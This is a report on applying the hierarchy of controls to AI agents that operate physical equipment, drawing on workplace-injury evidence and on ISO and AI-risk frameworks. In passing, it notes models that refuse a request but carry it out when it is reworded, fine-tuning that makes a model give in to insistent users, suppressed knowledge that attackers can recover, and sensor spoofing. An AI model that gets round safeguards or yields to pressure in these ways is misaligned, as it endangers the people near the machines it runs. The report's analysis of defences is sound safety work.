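# The hierarchy of controls for AI agents that operate physical equipment

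## The hierarchy of controls and how AI agents come to operate machines

The hierarchy of controls ranks measures that protect people at work from hazards in five tiers: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. Safety agencies advise employers to start at the top and move down only when the higher tiers do not give enough protection. The ranking was developed for human workers, who sometimes forget to read signs or put on goggles. Engineers have since begun to let embodied agents run some equipment. These are AI systems that choose actions for robots, laboratory instruments or industrial plant to carry out. Such an agent can also heed or miss a warning. Whoever installs one has to decide how much of the protection may depend on the agent noticing a hazard, and how much must work regardless of what the agent decides.

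### Five tiers at one machine

A shop might stamp brackets out of sheet steel on a power press. The operator feeds in each blank by hand, and an upper die comes down on a lower one with several tonnes of force. The hazard is the closing die. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, defines the five tiers, all of which apply to the press in some way.

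Elimination removes the hazard at its source. If the product's designer can do without the bracket, nobody needs to stamp it. Substitution replaces the hazard with something less hazardous. *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), gives the example of a process with less force, speed, temperature or electrical current, so the shop might make the bracket from thin aluminium on a smaller, slower press. A substitute can also be hazardous. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave an example in 1985. Carbon tetrachloride had served as a substitute for petroleum naphtha until people recognised that it was itself toxic, and some of the solvents that replaced it then came under suspicion too.

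Engineering controls keep the hand away from the die without reducing the die's force. The shop can fit a gate across the front of the press, with an interlock that prevents the stroke until the gate is shut and stops the press if someone opens it. *Risk Reduction Strategies* (Jensen, 2007) describes another control for the same machine, in which the operator must press two buttons at the same time. The buttons are placed so that both hands are a safe distance away when the die falls.

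Administrative controls change how people work. Here they would include training, a rule that operators feed blanks with tongs, a warning sign and a roster that limits hours at the press. Personal protective equipment is what the worker wears. It does little against this hazard, because gloves help protect hands from the sharp edges of the sheet but not from the die.

### Why the order runs this way

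Once fitted, the gate protects a tired operator on the night shift as well as a careful one in the morning. The tongs protect the operator only when used, which takes a new decision on each of thousands of strokes. According to NIOSH, administrative controls and protective equipment need "significant and ongoing effort by workers and their supervisors", while the upper three tiers work without much human involvement. Manuele (2008), in *Prevention Through Design*, adds that the upper tiers are harder for supervisors and workers to defeat.

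OTA made two further arguments about respirators that also apply more widely. First, a manager cannot watch every worker put on a mask, and an inspector may not see typical behaviour because people tend to behave better when observed. Second, a plant that contains a toxic gas at its source can keep masks ready in case the containment leaks, but a plant that already relies on masks has no further protection if they fail.

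Engineering controls also fail, as when a ventilation system's fan stops. They also cost more to install, and some employers and economists argued that firms should be free to choose the cheapest method that meets the exposure limit. OSHA estimated that its lead standard would cost one group of industries nearly $130 million a year with engineering controls and about $78 million if employers could use respirators. The argument holds only if the cheaper method protects workers equally well, which OTA doubted. It cited an estimate that hearing protectors reduced noise in real workplaces by about a third as much as in laboratory tests.

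Jensen raises a different objection in *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, accepting the preference for engineering but rejecting the single ranked list. Jensen argues that such lists sort measures into types and rank the types by assumption. Jensen keeps three priorities (eliminate the hazard, use engineering controls, use administrative methods) and leaves the strategies within each one unranked. For instance, a sign on the door of a noisy room protects nobody's ears without training, ear protectors within reach and a rule that someone enforces. This seems right about the bottom of the list, and it doesn't remove the main division between measures that work by themselves and measures that depend on someone acting. Manuele, who defends the ranked list, also expects most risks to need a combination of measures. The order is meant to keep people from settling for a lower step before exhausting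 the practical options above it.

In practice, people often choose controls from lower in the hierarchy. Ajslev, Møller and colleagues (2022), in *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact*, followed 12 well-regarded safety coordinators on Danish construction projects for 107 working days. Of the 280 measures the coordinators put in place, more than half were administrative and two were eliminations. NIOSH's guidance suggests one reason: elimination and substitution are hard to add to an existing process, though they may be the simplest and cheapest options while a process is still being designed. For anyone installing an AI agent, leaving out a dangerous tool is likewise cheapest before the rest of the system depends on it.

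### From belt guards to five tiers

Machine guards predate the hierarchy of controls. In 1877 Massachusetts passed the first American factory-inspection law to require guards on belts, shafts and gears, according to OTA's *A Short History of Private and Public Activities* (1985). Other states followed but rarely enforced these early laws, partly because many inspectors were political appointees who could not recognise an obvious hazard.

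By 1938 the preference for removing hazards was explicit. The commentary to an American standard on protective equipment used the example of granite cutting, advising employers to remove the dust with an exhaust system rather than let it into the air and give the cutters masks. The National Safety Council, an industry body founded in 1912, eventually listed four measures in order of effectiveness: eliminate the hazard, enclose or guard it, train people, and give them protective equipment. According to OTA, a 1969 standard on respirators made preventing contamination the "primary objective", and OSHA copied that paragraph word for word into its regulations in 1971.

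Ajslev and colleagues trace the present hierarchy to what Manuele called the safety decision hierarchy. This account can only be partial, because the physician William Haddon had published a list of ten strategies, beginning with not creating the hazard, in 1973, and OTA had titled a chapter "Hierarchy of Controls" in 1985. Manuele's 2008 list has six levels and places warning systems between safety devices and administrative controls, while NIOSH's five tiers have no separate level for warnings. Ajslev and colleagues put warning systems built into machinery under engineering controls but also list warning systems under administrative controls. The boundary between the two categories was therefore already unclear before anyone tried to classify an AI model as one or the other.

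### ISO 12100 and the path from hazard to harm

Designers of machinery work from a related scheme, the international standard ISO 12100, which reduces risk in three steps. The latest draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), defines them as follows:

- Inherently safe design eliminates hazards or reduces their risks by changing the machine's design or operating characteristics, without guards or protective devices.
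- Safeguarding uses guards and protective devices against the hazards that design cannot reasonably remove or the risks it cannot sufficiently reduce.
- Information for use tells the user about the risks that remain, through signs, signals and the instruction handbook.

These steps correspond roughly to the five tiers, with elimination and substitution together in the first step and engineering controls in the second. Information for use serves as an administrative control. Protective equipment and training fall mostly to the machine's user, so the draft distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user's measures as well. ISO (2003) justified the order on familiar grounds in an earlier edition, explaining that protection inherent in the machine is likely to stay effective, whereas even well-designed safeguards may fail or be violated,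 and users may ignore the instructions.

The 2025 draft extends the standard's scope to the main safety implications of artificial intelligence, and its passage on identifying hazards now refers to the "self-evolving behaviour" of AI in a machine. The draft covers only harm to people, though according to a note, the same process can be used for damage to property or the environment.

The rest of this report uses three definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard. Harm is physical injury or damage to health. The wording is the same in the 2010 edition, which Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces. At the press, the die is always a hazard. The hazardous situation begins when someone puts a hand under it, and harm follows if the die comes down. Removing the bracket from the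 product eliminates the hazard, and the interlocked gate prevents the hazardous situation.

Robotics researchers have turned the chain into logic. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, treat a robot's execution of a command as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. They write HS for the set of hazardous situations that someone could foresee for that command. The command is operationally safe if no state in the sequence is a hazardous situation:

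∀ sᵢ ∈ (s₀, …, sₙ), ∀ hs ∈ HS: ¬hs(sᵢ)

The definition is exact, but it depends heavily on what HS contains. HS omits any hazardous situation that nobody foresaw, so a command can meet the definition and still injure someone.

### Between an instruction and a movement

Companies have long used automation to protect workers. Manuele describes a company that mixed chemicals at two sites. After a reaction badly burned an employee, the company enclosed the process at one site, fed it automatically and ran it by computer from a control panel, which took the operator almost entirely out of danger. It couldn't afford to do this at the other site, so it bought the chemicals ready-mixed and added some mechanical feeding, but still needed extra administrative controls. At the first site, a person at the control panel still decided what the plant should do. An embodied agent takes over some or all of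 those decisions.

In a hypothetical laboratory, a bench holds a robot arm with a gripper, a rack of vials, a heater and a camera. A chemist types, "Warm vial 3 to 80 °C for ten minutes and put it back." A vision-language model, which takes in both text and images, interprets the request and finds the vial in the camera picture. A planner, often the same model, breaks the job into steps: grip the vial, place it on the heater, set the temperature, wait, and return the vial. Skill and driver software translates each step into commands that the arm and the heater accept. Many times a second, real-time controllers compare the arm's position and the heater's temperature with their targets and adjust the power to the actuators, which here are the motors and the heating element.

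Safeguards can sit at every stage.

| Layer | Its job on the bench | A safeguard that can sit there |
|---|---|---|
| Language or vision-language model | Interprets the request and the camera picture | Training or instructions to refuse or ask; a guard model, meaning a second AI model that judges the proposed action |
| Planner | Lists the steps | A check of the plan against written conditions |
| Skill and driver software | Turns steps into device commands | A command gate, software outside the model that blocks commands beyond fixed limits |
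| Real-time controller | Steers the motors and regulates the heat | Speed and force limits; a safety filter that alters the arm's motion as little as possible to keep it in a safe region |
| Actuator and surroundings | Moves and heats | A weaker motor; a thermal fuse; an enclosure with an interlocked door |

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, divides the system differently, into four layers. The physical layer holds the sensors and actuators, and the survey calls it the last line of defence against physical harm. The second layer contains drivers and messaging software, and the third handles perception, planning and control. The fourth is the cloud, which delivers updates and newly trained models, so a fault can reach laboratory equipment without anyone in the laboratory having changed anything. The survey also notes the spread of vision-language-action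 models, in which a single model turns images and instructions into movement. Such a model may produce no written plan, which would leave a safeguard that inspects plans with nothing to check.

A safeguard placed before the planner can still depend on a model's judgement. Obi and colleagues put a gate there that authorises a command, rejects it or defers to a person, and they add further checks during execution. The gate decides by fixed rules, but a language model lists the hazards they apply to. The gate therefore still relies partly on a model's hazard awareness, its ability to recognise a physical hazard and choose actions that avoid it.

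If a temperature probe slips out of a vial on the bench, it reads room temperature and the controller keeps adding heat. Even a model that knows a great deal of chemistry will not help, because the only reading it receives is false. A thermal fuse cuts the power regardless of the reading. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that an attacker who spoofs the sensors of a larger machine, such as a robot, can cause a collision that checks on the meaning of its instructions will not detect.

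In the other mishap, every part works as designed, but vial 3 contains acetone, which boils at 56 °C and gives off flammable vapour. The request to heat the vial to 80 °C contains no alarming words. A fuse that protects the heater from burning out won't stop the job, because the heater can run much hotter than that. A command gate with a limit of 50 °C would stop it, but would also block every harmless request to warm water to 80 °C. Only the model might read the label, connect it with the temperature and ask the chemist what was meant. It might also fail to do so, and the next request will depend on its judgement again. Which of these layers should provide most of the protection?

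## What workplace injury studies show about each kind of control

The hierarchy of controls recommends putting most of the protection in the equipment. The reasons for this come largely from experience and argument. For example, a gate still works when workers are tired, and a manager can't check every worker's mask all the time. Injury records can help test these reasons, because employers and governments have tried guards, lectures, fines and goggles on real workforces, and researchers have counted the injuries.

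*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) is a systematic review of workplace injury studies for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes such reviews on social questions. Dyreborg and colleagues knew of no other review that compared every broad type of safety measure.

### A hundred studies and their grades

The reviewers searched for research up to July 2015. They found about 43,000 titles and kept 100 studies, which tested 120 interventions. Most of the studies came from North America (58) or Europe (27), and health and social care was the largest field, with 35 interventions. The reviewers set aside another 94 studies that only measured one group before and after a change, because other events in the meantime could explain those results.

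In 16 of the 100 studies, researchers randomly assigned the intervention to workplaces or groups. Another 30 were controlled before-and-after studies, which compare a group that adopted a measure with one that did not. The other 54 were serial studies, which follow injuries over at least three points in time, often for years. Nearly half of these had no comparison group. Studies without one provide weaker evidence, but they are often the only practical way to evaluate a law, which takes effect everywhere on the same day.

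The reviewers checked the randomised and controlled studies for eleven possible weaknesses. They asked, for instance, whether the groups were alike at the start, whether the workplace had carried out the intervention, and whether anyone had explained why it should work. A study that passed eight checks counted as high quality and one that passed six as moderate. Serial studies had to pass eight of ten checks to count as high quality. The reviewers rated 38 of the 120 interventions as high quality, 32 as moderate and 50 as low. Researchers could almost never hide from workers that they were taking part, and people who know about a safety programme may report their injuries differently.

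A second grade covered the evidence for each kind of intervention as a whole. "Strong" evidence required at least three high-quality studies with consistent findings. "Moderate" evidence required two high-quality studies, or three of at least medium quality. "Limited" evidence required one high-quality study, or two of at least medium quality. Findings counted as consistent if the estimated effects were in the same direction, so a study could count towards strong evidence even if its result might have been due to chance.

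### Results by kind of control

Most of the results are odds ratios. Suppose that 10 of 100 nurses prick themselves with a needle in a year. The odds of injury are 10 to 90, or 0.111. On wards with a new type of needle, 4 of 100 do so, and the odds are 4 to 96, or 0.042. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of about 0.38. If p₁ is the share of workers who suffer an injury with the measure in place and p₀ the share without it, then:

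OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

A ratio below 1 means fewer injuries with the measure. When injuries are rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk of injury with the measure divided by the risk without it. Each estimate has a 95% interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data. If the interval includes 1, the data are consistent with the measure having no effect.

The table gives the main results that Dyreborg and colleagues report from randomised and controlled studies.

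| Measure | Design | Follow-up | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering: double surgical gloves | Randomised | Immediate | 0.33 (0.21 to 0.51) |
| Engineering: safety needles | Randomised | Up to 1 year | 0.72 (0.29 to 1.83) |
| Engineering: sharps containers and box cutters, pooled | Controlled | Up to 1 year | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.75) |
| Engineering: redesigned paper-mill line | Controlled | 1 to 3 years | 0.44 (0.26 to 0.74) |
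| Engineering: tree-cutting machines | Controlled | Over 3 years | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.52) |
| Teaching and education, pooled | Controlled | Up to 1 year | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.46) |
| Counselling and group discussion, pooled | Randomised | Up to 1 year | 0.67 (0.38 to 1.21) |
| Physical training, pooled | Controlled | Up to 1 year | 1.04 (0.75 to 1.44) |
| Enforcement of safety law | Controlled | Up to 1 year | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.95) |
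| Enforcement of safety law | Randomised | 1 to 3 years | 0.99 (0.89 to 1.10) |
| Enforcement of safety law, pooled | Controlled | 1 to 3 years | 0.95 (0.93 to 0.97) |

If 10 in 100 workers are injured each year, a ratio of 0.28 would reduce that to about 3, and a ratio of 0.90 to about 9. The review found strong evidence that engineering controls have a moderate effect over the first three years, and limited evidence that education has no effect. Enforcement has small effects, but inspections reach so many workplaces that they can still prevent many injuries. The long-term effect of enforcement is unclear because the review gives a pooled ratio of 0.77 in one place and 0.96 in another.

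Each of the engineering results has a limitation. The randomised trial of safety needles is consistent with anything from a 71% cut in the odds of injury to an 83% rise. The glove trial counted holes in gloves, which expose a surgeon to infection but aren't injuries. The paper-mill line started with about six times as many accidents as the comparison department. Managers tend to rebuild a line after a period of unusually many accidents, and such periods tend to end anyway, so some of the fall in accidents might have happened without the new machinery.

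The pooled figure of 0.28 comes from two studies, one of a safer container for used needles and one of a safer box cutter. In the container study, the ratio was 0.18 (0.11 to 0.29) for injuries that involved the container, but 0.85 (0.74 to 0.99) for all injuries from sharp instruments. Using the second ratio would raise the pooled figure to about 0.84, close to the result for education. The container works very well on the hazard it was built for, but a nurse can still prick a finger at the bedside. The ratios differ because of the container's coverage. Coverage is the share of hazardous situations that a safeguard is designed to act on.

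The comparison with education is also a little unfair. Dyreborg and colleagues point out that studies of campaigns and training often counted injuries of every kind, while studies of engineering controls tended to count only the kind the device addressed. If a lecture prevented some falls, its effect could be hard to detect in a total that also included burns, cuts and strained backs.

### Equipment and instruction in the same trade

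Comparisons within one trade avoid some of these problems. The clearest comes from West Virginia's logging industry, where some companies replaced part of their chainsaw work with feller-bunchers, machines that cut trees while the operator sits in a cab. Their odds of injury fell to about a quarter of those in the rest of the industry. The state also had a safety initiative for loggers, which combined eight hours of training for company representatives with site visits and incentives. Its odds ratio for injury was 1.00 (0.44 to 2.27). The best estimate is therefore that the initiative had no effect, although the interval is wide enough that it may have had a real benefit.

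The box-cutter study tested both approaches on young, inexperienced workers. Training them to use a cutter gave a ratio of 0.91 (0.39 to 2.12), and giving them a safer cutter gave 0.51 (0.19 to 1.37). This order matches the hierarchy, but neither result is statistically significant.

In the hospital trial of safety needles, the estimates were in the reverse order. Another group attended a one-hour interactive session on how needle injuries happen and how to prevent them, and had a ratio of 0.45 (0.15 to 1.31), against 0.72 for the new needles. Both intervals include 1, so the trial cannot show that the session worked better than the needles. It also doesn't support the claim that the needles worked better, even though it was a randomised trial that tested the two side by side.

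Some programmes aimed at people reduced injuries. A Swedish telephone company tried four such programmes on its drivers and followed the results for about two years. The ratio was 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) for practical driver training, 0.53 (0.36 to 0.77) for small-group discussions and 0.72 (0.53 to 0.96) for a group bonus that shrank with each accident. An information campaign had a ratio of 1.39 (0.96 to 2.01), which suggests a possible increase in accidents. The reviewers suspected that the discussions and the bonus had also affected which accidents drivers reported. The company had also agreed to follow up the drivers' suggestions, so the effect in the discussion group may not be due to discussion alone. In an industrial plant, a programme that changed how supervisors dealt with safety reduced minor injuries, with a ratio of 0.25 (0.11 to 0.58).

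Laws show a similar pattern, depending on what they require. After the United States required safer needle devices in 2000, the odds ratio for needle injuries was 0.68 (0.66 to 0.70), the clearest result among the laws studied. Permanently disabling injuries fell after a rule required training in surface mines, but other injuries did not follow the same pattern, and the reviewers did not attribute the drop to the rule. A standard on isolating machines from power during maintenance had no measurable effect on deaths (1.05, 0.87 to 1.27), possibly because few employers complied.

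### Safeguards that need a decision each time

The review's best-known conclusion is that engineering controls work best when they do not depend on a worker choosing to use them ("decision-to-use"). At the power press, the operator has to choose to use the tongs, but the interlocked gate works without that choice.

Three hospitals introduced safer needle devices, and needle injuries fell more at the two that removed the old devices. Both trained their staff first. Injuries fell to 0.20 of the earlier rate (0.07 to 0.55) at one and to 0.49 (0.43 to 0.56) at the other. The third, an 800-bed hospital in Texas, brought in safety syringes and needle-free drips but left the older equipment where staff could still choose it. Its rate fell only to 0.78 (0.65 to 0.93).

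In a fourth hospital study, workers had to trigger a sheath on the new needle after each blood draw. The hospital had removed the old needles, so workers had to use the new one. The study thus separates the decision to require a device from the decision to make it work without the worker's action. The ratio was 0.62 (0.51 to 0.75), which falls between the Texan hospital's result and those of the other two. A campaign and training accompanied the new needles and may explain some of the effect.

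Equipment for lifting patients depends heavily on staff choosing to use it. One hospital system installed mobile lifts and adopted a policy of minimal manual lifting. Injuries did not change at its medical centre (1.01, 0.79 to 1.29). They fell immediately at its community hospital (0.56), but few staff there used the lifts. The reviewers thought a more likely cause of the fall was that each clinical unit had begun paying for its own work injuries around that time, which gave staff a reason not to report them.

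The pooled figures are weaker evidence than these cases that passive controls, which work without anyone acting, do better. In the randomised and controlled studies, passive controls had a ratio of 0.31 (0.24 to 0.42), but the review gives no matching figure for controls that needed action. In the serial studies, the ratios were almost the same, at 0.58 (0.46 to 0.71) for passive controls and 0.55 (0.30 to 1.01) for controls that needed action. Dyreborg and colleagues read these numbers as a sign that passive controls do better, but the numbers give little support for that. One randomised trial directly compared catheters whose safety devices triggered automatically with catheters whose devices the user had to activate. The automatic kind protected better against splashes of blood, but the reviewers could not calculate an effect size from the published data.

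The devices were also hard to classify. The reviewers list a study of ceiling lifts in care homes under controls that work independently of human behaviour, but in their conclusions they cite the same study as an example of equipment that staff must decide to use. A ceiling lift fits both descriptions because it stays in place once fitted, but staff still have to put the patient in it.

Workers may not wear protective goggles even when they are available. *Eye irrigation as a first-line treatment and diagnostic method*, a study of emergency patients with something in the eye, includes 45 people who had been hurt at work, mostly metal workers and mechanics. Goggles were available to 62% of them, and 42% had attended a course on eye protection, but only 13% wore goggles during work. When asked why they didn't, 42% said goggles were unnecessary and 22% said they blocked the view. These figures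 overstate how often workers go without goggles, because workers whose goggles prevented an injury never reach the emergency department.

A little arithmetic can correct for this. If a share u of workers wears goggles, and goggles cut a wearer's risk by a fraction e, injuries in the whole workforce fall by u × e. The share of wearers among the injured, s, is lower than u, because wearers get hurt less often:

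s = u(1 − e) / (1 − ue)

*Epidemiological Characteristics of Work-Related Ocular Trauma in Southwest Region of China* cites a study from Taiwan in which eye protection reduced the risk of injury by up to 60%, and 18.4% of injured workers had been wearing it. If wearers and non-wearers did equally dangerous work, which may not be true, these figures imply that about 36% of the workforce wore eye protection. Injuries would then have fallen by about 22% (0.36 × 0.6), instead of the 60% possible if everyone had worn it. The same multiplication applies to any safeguard that people must choose to use, so even a very effective device gives poor protection if people seldom use it.

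### Nail guns in the United States, goggles in Norway

Pneumatic nail guns can drive a nail into a carpenter's hand or leg. A common type fires whenever the trigger is held and the nose touches something, including the user's knee. With a safer trigger, the gun fires only if the user presses the nose against the work before pulling the trigger. Hester Lipscomb, one of the Campbell reviewers, and colleagues followed apprentice carpenters over four years in which the safer trigger and training both became more common. Injuries per hour of tool use fell by 43%.

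The study was observational, so the researchers separated the effects of triggers and training statistically. They recorded each apprentice's trigger, training and injuries, then estimated how many injuries each factor could account for. The estimate was higher for the trigger than for training in every year. The training measure was crude because it recorded only whether an apprentice had ever been trained. The downward trend also just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), partly because there were fewer injuries to analyse.

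In the second case, managers at a metalworking site in Norway made eye protection compulsory. They gave workers caught without it two warnings, then dismissed them. Eye injuries fell at once from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, a drop of 93%, and stayed low for ten years. Contrary to the ranking, this combination of a rule and protective equipment, the two lowest tiers, had a larger effect than any of the engineering controls in the table above.

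The evaluation covered a single site, had no comparison group, and used simple injury rates. Even so, chance or a passing trend is unlikely to explain a sudden drop that lasted ten years. Bull, Moen and colleagues, in *Can work-related eye injuries be avoided?*, found a similar contrast between Norwegian industries. The rate of eye injuries in the automotive industry was nearly 40 times that in oil refineries, where eye protection is mandatory. The two industries differ in many other ways, so mandatory eye protection can explain only part of the gap.

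The policy worked by changing u. Goggles were as protective as before, but almost everyone presumably now wore them, because workers could lose their jobs for refusing. This rule is easier to check than most, since a supervisor can see from across the room whether someone is wearing goggles. A similar effort among metal workers in Italy relied more on persuasion, with interviews about why people avoided goggles, tailored brochures and individual advice from doctors. It also included equipment changes and unannounced inspections, and it reduced eye injuries by 42%. The Italian study had better comparisons than the Norwegian one.

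### Where the evidence is thin

Dyreborg and colleagues found only two studies of administrative controls as a separate class and judged the evidence insufficient. One covered small liquor stores that changed how they handled cash, lighting and signs to deter robbers. The other covered infection-control precautions among critical care nurses, which made no significant difference to their main source of exposure. Training is also an administrative control in the hierarchy, so the results for education and safety training are relevant to this tier too. But very few studies have tested written procedures, permits or warning signs on their own.

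The review also cannot show whether eliminating a hazard works better than guarding against it, because the reviewers grouped elimination, substitution and guards together as "engineering controls". The group includes tree-cutting machines, which are arguably a substitution, but also double gloves and a new firefighters' uniform, which would usually count as protective equipment. It even includes isolating dangerous prisoners in special prisons to protect prison guards. The reviewers recommend that future studies separate elimination, substitution and guards.

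The firefighters' uniform also shows how easily a study can overstate a device's effect. After New York's fire department introduced it, the odds of lower-body burns fell to 0.36 times their previous level (0.34 to 0.39). But head burns, which the uniform could not affect, fell by 40% in the same period, so something else was making the work safer, perhaps a change in the fires.

It is also uncertain how long the benefits of engineering controls last. Five serial evaluations that followed them for more than three years together suggested little effect, but none was of high quality. The tree-cutting machines did very well over a similar period, but only in one study. A hospital programme that combined lifting equipment with training suggests how a benefit could fade. Back injuries fell while the programme was being introduced, then fell more slowly as money ran short, storage became a problem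 and nobody was responsible for keeping it going.

Programmes that acted on both individuals and organisations look promising, but the studies show little about which parts work. The pooled ratio was 0.62 (0.40 to 0.96) in controlled studies, and the ratio was 0.88 (0.67 to 1.17) in the one randomised trial that counted injuries. Every randomised or controlled programme included at least one engineering control, so the equipment may account for most of the effect. The reviewers found training ineffective without other measures, but for the same reason they do not conclude that it is worthless. A worker still has to learn how to operate the safer machine.

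Newer research has not filled these gaps. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), written by the research institute RAND Europe, examined 53 reviews published since 2015. Only four were mainly about technology and engineering, compared with 12 about education and training. The report found the evidence sparse and uneven. Many of the underlying studies were of poor quality, and some measured what workers knew about safety but not whether injuries fell. The reviews used 16 tools to judge study quality and often left "safety" undefined.

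Behavioural programmes have more research behind them, with mixed results. *Effective Components of Behavioural Interventions Aiming to Reduce Injury within the Workplace* (2023) covers 19 earlier reviews of high-risk industries. Eleven reported fewer injuries or accidents, seven found changes only in outcomes such as knowledge, attitudes or behaviour, and one found no effect. Ten of the 19 rated their own evidence as weak. Programmes with several parts tended to do better, as did those tailored to a particular workforce. These findings are more favourable to behavioural measures than the Campbell review's, but the number of favourable reviews does not show the size of the effect. The programmes with several parts may also have included equipment, so their results may not be due to behavioural measures alone.

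### How much of the ranking is a finding

The studies support the main division in the hierarchy. Changing the equipment has usually prevented more injuries than trying to change the behavior of the people who use it, at least for the first few years and for the hazard that the equipment addresses. There are exceptions, and the Norwegian site is the most striking. Goggles can work extremely well when an employer can check that workers wear them and act on every lapse.

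The finer ordering is a design principle. No body of studies shows that elimination works better than substitution, substitution better than a guard, or a written procedure better than a respirator. Some of the ordering hardly needs a trial, because a toxic solvent that has been removed from a building cannot poison anyone there. The rest is sensible advice about which controls to consider first. Dyreborg and colleagues regard their results as consistent with the hierarchy, but chose not to structure their review around it because laws and workplace culture do not fit well into its tiers.

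None of these numbers transfers to AI agents. The workers in the studies left their goggles off because they were uncomfortable, blocked the view or seemed unnecessary. Goggles can't make a model uncomfortable, but a model can judge a precaution unnecessary. The ratio of 0.90 for education also doesn't predict what safety training does for a model. A lecture gives a nurse information that she may or may not use, while training a model changes the system that makes the decisions, so it could work much better or much worse.

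The same arithmetic does still apply to embodied agents. The benefit of a safeguard that depends on the agent's hazard awareness is again u × e. For the chemist's vial of acetone, e is close to 1, because not heating the vial removes the danger. The benefit therefore depends almost entirely on u, the share of such requests at which the model stops, and we cannot get u from injury studies of nurses and loggers.

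The needle studies also suggest that installing a safeguard should include removing the unsafe alternative. If an agent can send commands to a heater through either a checked route or an unchecked one, its operator is like the Texan hospital that kept the old syringes on the shelf beside the new ones. The installer can close the unchecked route with one decision, so that the agent can only use the checked one.

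## Deciding whether an AI safeguard is administrative or engineering

Teaching a laboratory's chemists not to heat acetone past its boiling point is an administrative control. Specialists disagree about how to classify training a model to refuse the same task. The classification matters because a firm that counts the training as an engineering control may decide that the lab bench needs few other safeguards.

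### Training a worker or designing a machine

On one view, a model's hazard awareness is like a worker's training. The developer supplies the knowledge in advance, and the model has to apply it to each request. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) take much the same view in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*. They work mostly at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in Illinois where language models already help run instruments. They advise treating such an agent as a "fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". They argue that written instructions can describe a limit to the model but cannot enforce it, because the model may misinterpret or misapply them.

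On the other view, the model is part of the machine, as a controller is part of a press. ISO (2003) dealt with control systems under inherently safe design, the first of its three steps. ISO's 2025 draft moves their design to the second step, with guards and protective devices. Neither edition groups control systems with signs and handbooks. By this reasoning, a developer who trains a model to avoid hazards is improving a controller rather than giving a worker safety training.

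A second argument for this view is that the person at risk doesn't have to act. The power press operator must remember to use the tongs to protect their own hand, whereas the chemist is protected without doing anything if the model notices the acetone. NIOSH prefers the upper tiers because they work "without significant human interaction". Taken literally, that criterion would make a model's hazard awareness an engineering control.

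Engineering controls are preferred to administrative ones because people are inconsistent. A model can be inconsistent too. It may refuse a request but carry out the same request when it is worded differently, whereas a thermostat responds the same way every time it gets the same reading at the same setting. Treating a model's safeguard as an engineering control is therefore justified only to the extent that the model behaves as predictably as other machine parts.

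### Two rankings that disagree

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, try to fit safeguards for advanced general-purpose models into the three-step order. They start with measures that act on the training data, such as leaving out text about chemical weapons, and liken these to inherently safe design. Measures that change the model's behaviour come next, and they call these "technical engineering controls". Examples are fine-tuning (further training on examples and feedback) and "unlearning", which is meant to remove knowledge the model already has. Monitors, filters and other mechanisms around the model come after those. Their operational controls include techniques that steer a model while it runs.

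They present this as an order of relative effectiveness but give several reasons to doubt it. Filtering the training data may robustly prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects, but it does not reliably remove simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Fine-tuning for human approval can teach a model to please its users, which in a lab might mean giving in to a chemist who insists that the vial is fine. Unlearning suppresses dangerous knowledge in most situations, but an attacker can bring it back with suitable prompts or more training, a weakness that would be unacceptable in a machine guard.

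In work introduced by the University of York's *New white paper* (2024), John McDermid and colleagues start from safety engineering and ask whether "guardrails" is too simple a way to think about controlling AI. They rank controls on five levels and put controls inside the model fourth, below conventional engineered controls and human control, though they call the order of the third and fourth levels debatable. It is hard to say in general whether human oversight or a model's training protects better. A person may catch an error that the training never covered, but a person who approves two hundred routine requests a day may also approve some without reading them.

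The two rankings disagree about whether measures inside the model come before or after conventional controls outside it. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group treats as the product. Training data shape the inherent characteristics of a model that a company sells, whereas the inherent characteristics of a robot arm that a company installs are its weight, reach and motor power, and the model is a component that might fail. Ziosi and colleagues also cover harms such as help with cyberattacks and fake intimate images, which no fence or interlock can contain. For equipment that can crush or burn someone, the York order fits better.

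There is also little scientific evidence to settle such disputes. Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell reviewed the safety literature in *What is a safety ‘control’?* and found no agreed definition of a control. They describe an earlier study of 66 publications that contained 21 versions of the hierarchy. That study concluded that such rankings generally rest on consensus or speculation.

McDermid and colleagues give the examples of flying a drone and treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A drone suits external controls because ordinary software can measure its height and position and keep it out of forbidden airspace, whatever route the model picks. Sepsis treatment allows only an internal control. The right treatment depends on the patient's changing condition, and a dose that saves one patient can harm another, so a fixed maximum would catch only gross errors. An external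 check that could catch subtle errors would need much the same medical judgement as the model.

An installer can sometimes turn a problem that requires judgement into one that ordinary software can handle. If the laboratory puts a barcode on every vial, for example, software can look up the acetone vial's contents and maximum temperature. The heater's safeguard then requires no more judgement than the drone's, as long as the barcodes are right.

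### Three questions to ask of a safeguard

A safeguard's name does not tell an installer what will happen when the model is wrong. The reasons for preferring engineering controls are more useful, and they suggest three questions:

1. Does the protection hold when the model misjudges?
2. Can the model skip or alter it?
3. Can engineers show its strength by established methods?

An engineering control should get the answers yes, no and yes.

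The first question is whether the safeguard depends on the model deciding to use it. Suppose the model mistakes a vial of acetone for water. An instruction never to overheat flammable liquids won't stop it from overheating the vial, because the model doesn't think the instruction applies. A 50 °C limit in the heater's driver still works, because it applies whatever the model thinks the liquid is.

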